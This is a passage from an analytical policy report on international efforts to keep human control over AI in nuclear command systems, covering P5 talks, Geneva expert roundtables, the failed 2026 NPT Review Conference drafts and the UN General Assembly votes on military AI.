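Other disputes take up the agenda. The United States wants all five to hold talks on strategic stability, which would bring China into arms control, but Shah warns that this would create expectations the process cannot meet. The P3 proposed in May 2026 that the five discuss how to monitor nuclear tests. On 8 October, around the time of the New York meeting, an American official publicly repeated charges that China and Russia had tested in secret. Several diplomatic observers described the presentation to Kimball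 as "confrontational". France and Britain took no part when the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in Shenzhen in November, which suggests that the three countries with the largest arsenals may not deal with each other through the P5 process.

### The expert roundtables in Geneva

Participants in unofficial dialogues can discuss AI more freely because what they say does not commit their governments. One such dialogue, the Normandy P5 Initiative, takes its name from a manifesto on nuclear war that Nobel Peace laureates and other thinkers issued in 2019. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy runs it with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, and invites non-government experts from the five countries.

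The experts first took up AI and NC3 in a single session at their Geneva roundtable in December 2023. The organisers thought it went so well that they devoted their 2024 work to the subject, with an online meeting on 24 June and a second roundtable in Geneva on 5 and 6 December. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns about the dangers of AI, helped pay for both 2024 meetings. The organisers wrote the summaries and state that neither is a consensus document, so readers cannot tell how many experts supported a given point or which countries they came from.

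The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises the June discussion, which covered much more than who gives the order. Many of the experts thought the main problem was that AI could shorten the time a leader has to decide. They pointed out that a human in the loop would not be enough, because the officials who brief a leader might have used AI to compile the briefing. They also mentioned research suggesting that younger people can be overconfident in AI output and less able to challenge it.

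They also warned that a state might come to believe an adversary can use AI to find all of the state's hidden missiles and submarines. It would then doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike and might use them earlier in a crisis. This danger would exist even if nobody put AI into nuclear command. A promise of human control would not address it, because humans would be the ones deciding to use the weapons earlier.

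The experts seem to have disagreed on how to proceed, since the summary contains two pieces of advice that are hard to combine. Many stressed that governments could not discuss AI in isolation from threats to computer networks and satellites. But according to the summary, the five could also achieve a joint declaration if they "compartmentalised" the issue. The second approach seems better for a first step, because adding cyber and space weapons would bring in the disputes over those subjects, and a statement about who decides on nuclear use makes sense without them.

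Beyond a declaration, the experts suggested that the five states tell each other what they fear and what assurances they could give about their own systems. These talks might lead to an understanding that none of them would use the most dangerous systems. The experts thought the P5 process was the obvious place for this, provided that governments sent people who knew the subject. They also thought it would require strong direction from the five leaders.

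The experts met again in December, the day after the official P5 meeting in Dubai ended. They welcomed the Seoul Blueprint and the sentence agreed by Biden and Xi, but said more work was needed to define the human's role so that human judgement would "remain meaningful". They went much further than any government on the technology. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025) includes the observation that militaries should not use neural networks at all, least of all in nuclear systems. Neural networks are programs that learn patterns from data, and most of today's AI uses them, including image recognition and chatbots. The summary describes them as unpredictable and "non-deterministic", meaning the same input can produce different outputs. It treats programs that follow fixed rules, such as route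 planners, as more acceptable, as long as the people who use them for decisions have other sources to compare.

This goes too far to be a useful proposal for the P5. Taken literally, it would require the United States to stop using machine learning to sort satellite images. It is also partly wrong, because engineers can build a neural network that always gives the same answer to the same input. The more serious worry is the lack of real nuclear attacks to train such a network on. Older technology is not necessarily safe either, as the Soviet Oko system's false alarm showed.

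Saltini had proposed something narrower a year earlier, after a workshop in which experts from the five countries played through crises where a state believed its adversary had added AI to its NC3. She recommended that the five quickly agree to a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3, with a scoring system to decide which models qualify. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would be the clearest case, because they can confidently produce false information and nobody can fully trace how they reached it. For less risky models, she preferred bilateral talks between governments on keeping human control, and unofficial dialogues on how to make human oversight work in practice.

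Her proposal allows the uses that all five governments want, so it is more realistic than a ban on neural networks. The five would still have to agree on a score for each type of model, and a state would have to reveal something about its software to show that it was respecting the moratorium.

The December summary also has a long list of recommendations, some of which governments could carry out alone. They could inspect and audit the AI in their own NC3, for example, and protect it against hacking and false signals. Others need all five:

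- add terms on AI and NC3 to the P5 glossary
- develop international standards for testing AI used in NC3
- set up a rapid means of contact in case an AI system malfunctions or someone doubts its output
- write joint guidelines against systems that might start a pre-emptive strike automatically because an algorithm predicts an attack
- hold regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats on AI
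- give the subject to the new experts' track of the official process.

The glossary is the most promising of these because a working method already exists, China has led the work from the start, and the five can define terms without revealing how their systems work. Test standards would be much harder because the five would need to discuss what their systems do. The means of contact would have to build on existing links, which vary among the five. According to Shah, the United States and Russia have centres that are staffed around the clock and have never lost contact. Not every pair among the five has anything comparable, and no channel connects all five.

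Shah's own proposals for the official process are similar. He wanted Britain to get agreement that delegations would include technologists, and perhaps to create a working group on AI that would develop common minimum standards, including for "meaningful human control". Russia objects to that phrase, so the group would probably have to start with a different one. There is no public sign that Britain achieved any of this before its term ended.

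It is unclear how much of the experts' work reaches the officials. Shah warns the five not to assume that the many unofficial dialogues are coordinated or that their findings reach the right people, and suggests regular briefings to P5 officials. No government is known to have adopted any of the Geneva recommendations as a result of the meetings. The process has its own Young Professionals Network, which the five decided to launch as a pilot in 2021 to bring together younger academics and specialists from their countries. Britain supported the network during its term.

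### The appeal for fail-safe reviews

Both the June and December summaries recommended that each country carry out a fail-safe review, an internal examination of its safeguards against an accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear launch. On 13 February 2026, 75 former officials, officers and experts called for the same reviews in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). Four other organisations joined the appeal, including the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. The appeal followed private dialogues with nuclear-armed states in 2024 and 2025.

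The appeal names three failures that a review should look for, but it doesn't include a checklist. The first is unauthorised use, in which someone launches a weapon without authority. The second is inadvertent use, for instance when a smaller clash escalates by accident. The third is mistaken use, in which a leader acts on a false warning. The signatories say that AI in warning systems, threat assessments and decision-making could increase the risk, and that hackers, including some who do not work for any state, can now disrupt command and early-warning systems.

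A review of this kind for AI would presumably trace a warning from the sensor to the president and examine, at each step, what software does to the warning, what happens if the software is wrong, and who would notice. This would cover much of what the national promises leave out. It would also cover a deliberate launch based on a mistake, which the leaders' statement of January 2022 does not mention, although it does mention unauthorised and unintended use.

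A state can examine and repair its own systems without a treaty. It does not have to negotiate, give up weapons, let in inspectors or publish what it finds, so the consensus rule and secrecy that hold up the P5 process do not stop it. It also has a selfish reason to act, since a false alarm in its own systems could start a war that destroys it. Its adversaries benefit too, even if they never see the results.

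Outsiders cannot tell whether a review was thorough or took place at all. A military that wants more AI in its warning systems could review them, approve them and announce that they are safe. The signatories hope reviews would lead to new talks between governments, but that would require governments to share at least some of what they learned.

The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, one of the five organisations, announced the appeal in *Supporting Nuclear Fail-safe* (2026), which makes it sound slightly firmer than it is. The announcement describes the signatories as calling for reviews and urging the P5 to issue a joint statement in support. In the appeal itself, they call on states to strengthen their safeguards, say that this "could include" a review, and ask the P5 to "consider" a joint statement at the review conference that opened in April.

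The appeal's most prominent signatories are American and British. They include Mike Mullen, once the most senior American military officer, John Scarlett, a former head of British intelligence, and Paul Dean, who in 2024, as a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to promise human control. A former head of India's nuclear forces and a former Pakistani army chief also signed, which matters because the appeal is addressed to every nuclear-armed state. The two signatories for China are academics and think-tank figures. The only signatory listed under Russia is an independent researcher who is also listed under Greece, so the appeal shows little about what the Russian establishment thinks.

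The five states are not known to have issued the joint statement. In May, Lazar-Sury did not mention fail-safe reviews when she listed their commitments, though such reviews could be among the measures the states promised to examine. A government may also have begun a review without announcing it, since the appeal is only for internal reviews.

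## AI in the drafts of the 2026 NPT Review Conference

The review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. The signatories had wanted the P5 to issue a statement on fail-safe reviews there. The five had met in Casablanca beforehand, but Liang and Flatoff (2026) reported in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference* that diplomats thought they were unlikely to issue any joint statement in New York. For 15 days in May, the draft of the conference's final document called for human control over nuclear weapons. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided, removed the passage on 21 May. The conference ended the next day without adopting any document, because of a dispute unrelated to AI.

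### How a review conference writes its text

The NPT's 191 parties review the treaty about every five years. A preparatory committee meets in the years before each review conference and can recommend what the conference should agree on. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* reported that the last session before 2026 produced none. Viet therefore had no agreed text to start from.

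Governments begin with speeches, national reports and working papers. A working paper often contains sentences that its sponsors want in the final document. For example, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published one that would have the nuclear-weapon states report on their disarmament steps in 2028. The president then writes a draft, listens to objections and issues a revised version. Viet presented his first draft early, ten days into the conference, to leave more time for negotiation.

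Any party can block the final document, but the president has some power over reluctant governments. If a draft has wide support, he can put it forward despite the last objectors and make them block it in public (Elbahtimy 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Delegates can also write their differences into the text. At one early review conference, "agreeing to disagree" helped delegates adopt a final declaration, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA.

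Going through a text line by line works badly with this many governments. Delegates tried it on 18 May and had not finished the preamble after two full sessions, according to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026), suggests why. Several delegations wanted to add a reference to other treaty provisions to a paragraph on peaceful nuclear energy. Egypt pointed out that the paragraph already repeated the treaty word for word.

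Viet then switched to private consultations and a much shorter text. It had 45 operative paragraphs, which contain what the parties agree to do, down from 93, and no longer included the passage on human control.

### The passage, draft by draft

Viet issued a first version, known as the zero draft, and then four revisions. Accounts differ on whether there were four drafts or five, apparently because some leave out the zero draft.

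In the zero draft of 6 May, he called for the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times and for measures against the risks of emerging technologies. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes two of these risks: interference with command and control, and "the entanglement of conventional and strategic forces". Forces are entangled when, for instance, one satellite serves both kinds, so an attack meant to weaken the conventional forces could look like the start of a nuclear strike.

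The fullest record of the wording is *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), an unsigned comparison of the drafts on a user-made web page. The page carries a warning that nobody has verified it, though parts of it match the UN's summary and the Arms Control Association's reports. In this version, Viet also called for "transparent and evidence-based discussions" on human control among all the parties. That could have been the most useful part, because it would have given states without nuclear weapons a standing reason to ask the P5 what their promises meant.

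The passage had broad support. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that backed some version of it. Cambodia stressed that no government can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Mexico backed the passage even though some Latin American governments had worried that similar language in the REAIM Blueprint would legitimise nuclear weapons. They may have minded it less in a document about disarmament, where, according to the unsigned comparison, the sentence begins "Pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

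The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that several delegations found the zero draft too weak on AI in nuclear command. Several also wanted it to require the nuclear-weapon states to keep effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Viet partly met both requests in the first revision, on 13 May. It referred to emerging technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. In the unsigned comparison, the zero draft does not name AI. According to the same comparison, Viet also replaced a reference to control over nuclear weapons with "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons", and welcomed the statements that nuclear-weapon states had already made.

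If that is accurate, the passage became more specific about AI but narrower about control, since it no longer clearly covered moving the weapons or raising their alert level. The new wording resembled the P3's 2022 promise, except that it did not cover the information used to make a decision. Viet may have hoped that the P5 would find it hard to reject wording so similar to their own.

He kept the passage in the second revision, issued on the weekend before the line-by-line session, but it was gone from the third, on 21 May. Elbahtimy (2026) noted the same day in *One Day To Go* that only a reference to "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" remained. That reference, one item in a list of possible subjects for reducing risk, stayed in the final draft.

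| Draft | Date in May 2026 | Human control | AI and other technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 6 | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures against the risks of emerging technologies |
| First revision | 13 | Human control and involvement in decisions to employ the weapons (unverified wording) | The same, "in particular artificial intelligence" |
| Second revision | 16–17 | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" | Measures against the risks of AI |
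| Third revision | 21 | No mention | "Discussions on risks and benefits" of emerging technologies |
| Final draft | 22 | No mention | As in the third revision |

### Whether Russia alone objected

In *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026), Tariq Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Rauf followed the drafts closely and circulated a comparison of the last two to diplomats. But he dates the deletion of that language a day late, to the final draft of 22 May, so his account of this passage is not completely reliable.

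Like Rauf, Sethi and Samudra report that Russia objected, and they name no other objector. The Arms Control Association's weekly reports and the UN's account of the closing session don't name anyone who opposed the passage. Only Rauf claims that no other state objected.

The drafts do not record who asked for a change, and the known working papers on the subject show only who was in favour. The decisive cuts came after the private consultations, where a government could object without outsiders knowing. Elbahtimy wrote that the deletion would ease objections from states reluctant to accept binding constraints on military AI, but he did not name them.

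Russia is the only state known to have objected to the passage on AI. The other four nuclear-weapon states may have been glad that it did. None of them had voted for Mexico's General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command the previous autumn, and there is no report that any of them defended the passage in New York. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the five as working together to remove specific commitments from the document, despite their quarrels with each other.

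Russia's only recorded reason for objecting is that it considered the reference unnecessary. This seems odd, because in its national report Russia had just promised "decisive human involvement". It may have thought its own declaration was enough.

In the same report, as Strategic Simplicity summarises it, Russia argues that steps to reduce nuclear risk cannot be separated from the wider security situation and would achieve nothing under present conditions. This view may help explain why Russia described its own practice but refused a shared text that would let others question it. Rauf adds that Russia had insisted on heavily hedged wording in earlier drafts, so it may have tried to weaken the passage before having it removed.

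### Why the conference adopted nothing

Viet circulated the eight-page final draft at around midnight, as the last day began. He had left only one paragraph in brackets, which usually show that delegates have not agreed on the text. That paragraph contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball, on condition of anonymity, that the United States insisted on keeping this language. Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage on the attacks on its nuclear facilities, which the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025 and 2026. Iran maintains that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The United States said it had been ready to accept the final draft and accused Iran of "holding Treaty members hostage".

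Viet decided not to put the document forward. He told reporters that no one had blocked consensus, because he had seen there was none and wanted to stay neutral. He called the Iranian paragraph "a very important reason" for the failure but said other sections had caused difficulties too. Overnight he had dropped paragraphs on North Korea and on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently because of Russian objections. The cuts annoyed Japan, South Korea and several European states. Elbahtimy thinks other disputes could also have prevented agreement, and that by then many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the text passed.

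Neither Viet nor these observers include AI among the reasons they give. The passage on human control had been removed a day before the talks over Iran collapsed, and a compromise on Iran would not have restored it. The parties would have adopted a document that, on this subject, mentioned only discussions about emerging technologies.

### Avoidance by the nuclear powers or a fault in the rule

Sethi and Samudra blame the nuclear-armed states for the loss of the passage. A few months after facing a General Assembly resolution on human control, these states would not accept even softer wording. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the states want to keep the question open as a "bargaining chip" for future negotiations. That motive is speculation, and the chip would be a weak one because each of the P5 had already made some promise of its own.

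The evidence that the nuclear-weapon states avoided commitments in general is much stronger. According to the UN's account, the final draft dropped the first draft's language on no first use, a successor to New START and the urgency of disarmament. The section on reducing risk also became weaker. In the second revision, Viet urged the five to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war, including the lowest feasible levels of alert, but in the third he called on them only to "explore voluntary measures".

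The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) quotes the association's director, Daryl Kimball, who accused the five nuclear-weapon states of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against other states. The association campaigns for disarmament, and the nuclear powers describe the negotiations differently. France and Russia, for instance, objected to calls for urgent action on the grounds that they separate disarmament from the strategic situation.

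The other explanation is that, under the consensus rule, a single dispute can block everything else the parties might have agreed on. This has now happened at three conferences in a row. In 2015, the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Kimball blames the five for the weak text but also says that a review conference could never have resolved the dispute over Iran.

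On the last afternoon, the United States tried to save part of the 2026 text by proposing to adopt seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the idea, and China said it was not feasible to pick out one part of a package. The proposal failed because it also needed consensus.

The first explanation better accounts for the removal of the passage on AI, though the consensus rule helped. Russia could not have removed such a popular passage by itself if the conference had decided by majority. But the rule does not always favour the nuclear powers. The United States tried to remove support for the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, and Kimball reports in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the vast majority of parties insisted on keeping that support in the final draft.

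Supporters of human control do not seem to have fought as hard. One possible reason is that earlier conferences had endorsed the test ban, so dropping it would have been a visible retreat. No review conference had ever agreed on anything about AI in nuclear command, so leaving it out did not mean abandoning an earlier commitment.

### What remains until 2031

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed after the conference that the treaty's legal obligations remain in force, but none of them deals with AI. The parties last agreed on a final document in 2010, so there is no older text on human control to rely on either.

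The national reports and working papers, including the American pledge to keep a human in the loop and Russia's statement, stay on the record, and each government remains politically answerable for what it submitted. The drafts show what Viet thought might be acceptable in early May, but they bind no state because the conference never adopted them. Groups of governments also issued joint statements, which need no consensus. The statements that the UN and the Arms Control Association describe were about nuclear testing, North Korea, disarmament education and talks on strategic stability, and none is known to have dealt with AI.

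With the failure, the parties also lost a practical way to follow up on the promises. The paragraphs that the United States tried to save would have set up discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' national reports at the next review conference. The third revision gave each of the five its own session, with questions sent in advance by other governments. A government could have asked Russia what counts as "decisive" involvement, or the United States whether a person checks the data before it reaches the president. Viet had weakened the plan by the final draft, which made the sessions private, but even private answers would have given the parties more than they get now.

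The next review conference is due in New York in 2031. A group of states led by the Netherlands wanted to hold it a year earlier, with two preparatory meetings instead of three, but too few others agreed. Governments can raise the issue of human control again at the preparatory meetings in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030.

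## The UN General Assembly's votes on military and nuclear AI

A single party can block the final document of an NPT review conference, but the UN General Assembly decides by majority. On 1 December 2025, almost six months before the 2026 review conference in New York failed, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour.

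This text, resolution 80/23, was the Assembly's first on AI in NC3. A separate series of resolutions on military AI in general began a year earlier and has much wider support.

### Military AI in general

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on 24 December 2024. It was the first on AI in the military domain, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had founded REAIM, sponsored the resolution. In it, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, and resolved to bridge the divides between countries over responsible military use of AI.

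The General Assembly also had the Secretary-General write a report. Member states, regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, companies, scientists and campaigners sent in their views for the annex. Russia and Pakistan both set out positions on human control, which other governments can quote back to them. But because the views were submitted in writing, nobody had the chance to ask contributors what they meant.

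The report was to concentrate on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Those talks deal with weapons that select and attack targets, so any rules they produce will not cover NC3, including the software in a warning system or a president's briefing. In 2025, the Assembly voted 164 to 6 to urge the convention's members to finish their work.

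The second resolution on military AI in general, 80/58, passed on the same day as the one on NC3. The First Committee had approved 80/58 by 166 votes to 5, and the full Assembly adopted it by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions each time. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

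The United States had voted for the 2024 text. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation for the change, that the new resolution might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The resolution provided only for three days of talks and a summary of them, so the American delegation was objecting to what might come later. Donald Trump had also taken office between the two votes, and Klare links the American position to his aim of dominance in AI.

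States held the talks in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and non-governmental organisations also took part. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that this was the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The Assembly had asked governments to discuss the Secretary-General's report, proposals for new norms, and next steps. But it had called only for an "informal exchange", so participants did not have to agree on a text.

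Russia attended the talks although it had voted against holding them. The clearest known result is that most of the states present wanted a new UN process on military AI, but Harjani noted that they reached no specific points of agreement. The UN disarmament office was to summarise the talks for the Assembly's autumn session. It is unclear how much time, if any, the delegates spent on nuclear weapons.

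### What the Assembly demands in resolution 80/23

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments on the text that became the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly's record of the October draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. None of the six sponsors has nuclear weapons, though nuclear powers tested theirs in Kazakhstan and Kiribati.

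The preamble sets out the sponsors' concerns that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have, especially when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI systems can also malfunction, be hacked or "hallucinate" (produce false output). The Assembly warns that such failures could lead to the accidental, unintended or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

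Four operative paragraphs follow, each with its own verb.

In paragraph 1, the Assembly "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, "human control and oversight is maintained" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. This is wider than any of the national promises. It applies to whole systems, including satellites, radars, briefing software and radio links, as well as to the final decision. Unlike the 2022 promise by Britain, France and the United States, it does not exempt actions that are not "critical". It also covers automation without AI, such as the Soviet Perimetr. But the Assembly does not define control or oversight. Russia holds that limits set in advance can count as control, and on that view a state could comply with very little human involvement when the system operates.

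In paragraph 2, the Assembly "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over NC3 systems that include AI. The policies should also make clear that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments should tell the relevant forums how they put this into practice, though only voluntarily and without harming national security.

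"Operationalizing" is the most demanding word in the resolution, because no nuclear-armed state has publicly explained how its promise works in practice. "Initiate decisions" is harder to interpret. If software detects missiles and triggers an emergency call to the president, it has arguably initiated a decision, even though the president makes it. In *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, read the phrase more strictly, writing that such systems "will not be capable of" initiating these decisions. That would require engineers to build the limit into the machine, whereas the Assembly's wording would allow a government to keep a capable machine and promise not to use it that way.

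Paragraph 2 is also unclear about whom it covers. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon States" means the P5. But India called itself a nuclear-weapon state in the First Committee the day before the vote, and North Korea told the same meeting that its nuclear status was irreversible. Israel, which does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, could say the paragraph does not apply to it. Paragraph 1 avoids the problem by not naming anyone.

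In paragraph 3, the Assembly "stresses" the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and leaves the work to existing disarmament bodies, meetings of treaty members and regional forums. In paragraph 4, it "decides" to put the subject on the agenda for its next annual session.

Only paragraph 4 of the resolution on nuclear command has an effect of its own. Mexico told the committee that the text would cost nothing and would not create any new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The resolutions on military AI in general led to a report and three days of meetings, while the one on nuclear command provided for neither. RSIS (January 2026) calls the nuclear resolution "a key platform for ongoing multilateral dialogue", which overstates what an agenda item does.

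### How states voted on it

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Klare dates the vote to 6 November 2025, but that must be too late, because delegates were already explaining their votes on the draft on 3 November. The committee was voting on its nuclear drafts on 31 October, as the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025) shows.

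When the full Assembly voted on 1 December, there were three more votes in favour than in committee and one more against, from the Central African Republic. Argentina and Burundi had already voted against the draft in committee, along with six nuclear-armed states. Argentina's vote may have had little to do with AI, since Argentina, Israel and the United States were also the only states to vote that day against a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East.

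The UN's account lists every state that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained, so any nuclear-armed state not listed must have voted in favour or not voted.

| State | Nuclear command (80/23) | Military AI in general (80/58) | Reported objection to 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Leaves out AI's possible benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | For or did not vote | Same as the United States |
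| France | Against | For or did not vote | Same as the United States |
| Russia | Against | Against | Premature, wrong forum, undefined terms |
| China | Abstained | For or did not vote | Similar to the other P5 states, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | For or did not vote | None known |
| Pakistan | Abstained | For or did not vote | Leaves out risks beyond NC3 and differences among nuclear-armed states |
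| Israel | Against | Against | None known |
| North Korea | Against | Against | None known |

Many of the 44 governments that abstained on the AI resolution probably oppose a ban on nuclear weapons but did not want to vote against human control. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the treaty banning nuclear weapons by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. That resolution had almost the same number of supporters as the one on AI but five times as many opponents. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, voted against it in committee and abstained on AI. Pakistan announced that it would oppose it and also abstained on AI.

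### The objections and the sponsors' answers

The committee's procedure gives sponsors little chance to reply to critics. Sponsors can introduce their draft but may not explain their votes on it, while other delegations can explain theirs for up to five minutes. Mexico introduced the draft on 30 October, and Russia attacked it about an hour later, when Mexico could no longer respond under that procedure. The sponsors' answers are therefore mostly in the text, which they had revised over the previous months.

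Russia objected that governments do not agree on what AI or human control means. Without shared terms, its delegate said, any commitment would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. This is a fair description of the resolution, which defines neither term. The sponsors left definitions for later, calling for "common understandings" in paragraph 3, whereas Russia wants them first. Within six months, however, Russia itself promised "decisive human involvement" in its national report without defining the phrase.

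Switzerland voted for the draft but shared some of these doubts. In the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate says that the text does not deal with what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, or set out concretely enough how the follow-up should work. Switzerland also abstained in a separate vote on the preamble's paragraph about malfunctions and intrusion. It thought the paragraph confused the weaknesses of AI with those of any digital system, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Egypt, which also supported the draft, objected to the word "possible" in the title, saying the risks were real.

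Russia also thought the Assembly was the wrong forum. It wanted nuclear-armed states to lead any discussion, because the subject is so sensitive, and to consider AI together with the wider strategic balance. The sponsors had tried to meet this kind of objection by leaving the work to existing bodies instead of creating a new one. However, the nuclear-armed states have done little with the subject in their own meetings. The P5 have no joint text on AI, and Russia objected again when the passage on human control came up at the NPT review conference, one of the treaty meetings paragraph 3 refers to.

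Secrecy was part of Pakistan's case. RSIS reports that Pakistan thought the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage NC3 and what they disclose about it. A state with a small arsenal and a hostile neighbour may well fear that publishing its procedures would help an attacker. The sponsors addressed this in paragraph 2 by making reporting voluntary and adding the exception for national security, which protects secrets but also allows a government to report nothing.

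According to RSIS, France, Britain and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. They were right about the wording, since the preamble mentions opportunities only for disarmament, such as better verification, and not the use of AI to catch a false alarm or give a leader more time. But Australia, Switzerland and Japan made much the same complaint, and none of them voted against the text. Australia and Switzerland voted in favour, and Japan abstained. So the lack of balance can hardly be the whole reason for the three votes against.

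A government that has already promised human control could also say that it does not need the Assembly to demand it. Russia argued similarly in 2026, when it called the passage in the NPT draft unnecessary. Mexico and its partners had allowed for existing pledges by addressing paragraph 2 only to states that had not yet published a policy. They also quoted two earlier promises in the preamble, one that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 and an older one by France and Britain. The United States, France and Britain still voted against the resolution, and China abstained.

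Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition during the consultations, and complained that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. If Mexico made these concessions to win over those states, they failed, but they probably helped win over others. Switzerland said the draft's improved focus and balance were among its reasons for voting yes.

### Why a government would make the promise and reject the demand

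In Seoul in September 2024, France, Britain, the United States and Pakistan all endorsed the REAIM Blueprint, which calls human control of nuclear decisions "especially crucial". Fourteen months later, France, Britain and the United States voted against the Assembly's resolution, and Pakistan abstained. Both texts refer to the elimination of nuclear weapons as a goal and neither is legally binding, so those features cannot explain why the four states endorsed one but not the other.

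One change is that the Assembly's demand covers every part of NC3, whereas the Blueprint covers only actions critical to a decision on nuclear use. The change is larger for China, because the sentence it agreed with the United States in 2024 covers only the decision itself. These governments want to use AI in warning and decision support, and they may have worried that others would later cite the resolution against such uses.

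The Assembly also asked states to publish how they carry out the principle. To explain how the control works, a government would have to say something about the software in its command systems, and it might find its own practice hard to defend.

The third difference is who can judge whether a state is meeting the standard. A government interprets its own national promise, but once the Assembly has adopted a common standard, a state without nuclear weapons can ask whether the United States or Pakistan meets it. ORF thinks the major nuclear powers voted no to avoid future commitments that could constrain their strategy, and RSIS thinks they wanted to prevent expectations from forming. This fits what several of them said on related matters. The United States feared that even three days of talks might lead to global governance, and Russia has asked who would decide whether a state's use of AI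 is "responsible".

The three explanations are compatible. The last is probably the most important because it applies to all nine states, including those that have promised nothing, but it is still an inference. A vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. Three of the opponents, France, Britain and the United States, have made some of the most detailed promises to prevent that.

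India's abstention is harder to explain. Its spoken explanation before the vote covered several nuclear drafts but not this one. That October, it had told the committee that human judgement and oversight were essential in military AI, as part of a general framework with five principles, including reliability and transparency. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, given how firmly politicians control the weapons. But ORF also advises India to upgrade its NC3 and avoid "doctrinal rigidity", and the same concerns may explain why India abstained.

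### The 2026 session

Because of paragraph 4, AI in nuclear command was due to be on the First Committee's agenda in October 2026, and it came up in the debate. India said on 19 October that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. It spoke more specifically than it had the year before, when it abstained. News India Times describes growing anxiety about AI in nuclear command as a defining feature of the session.

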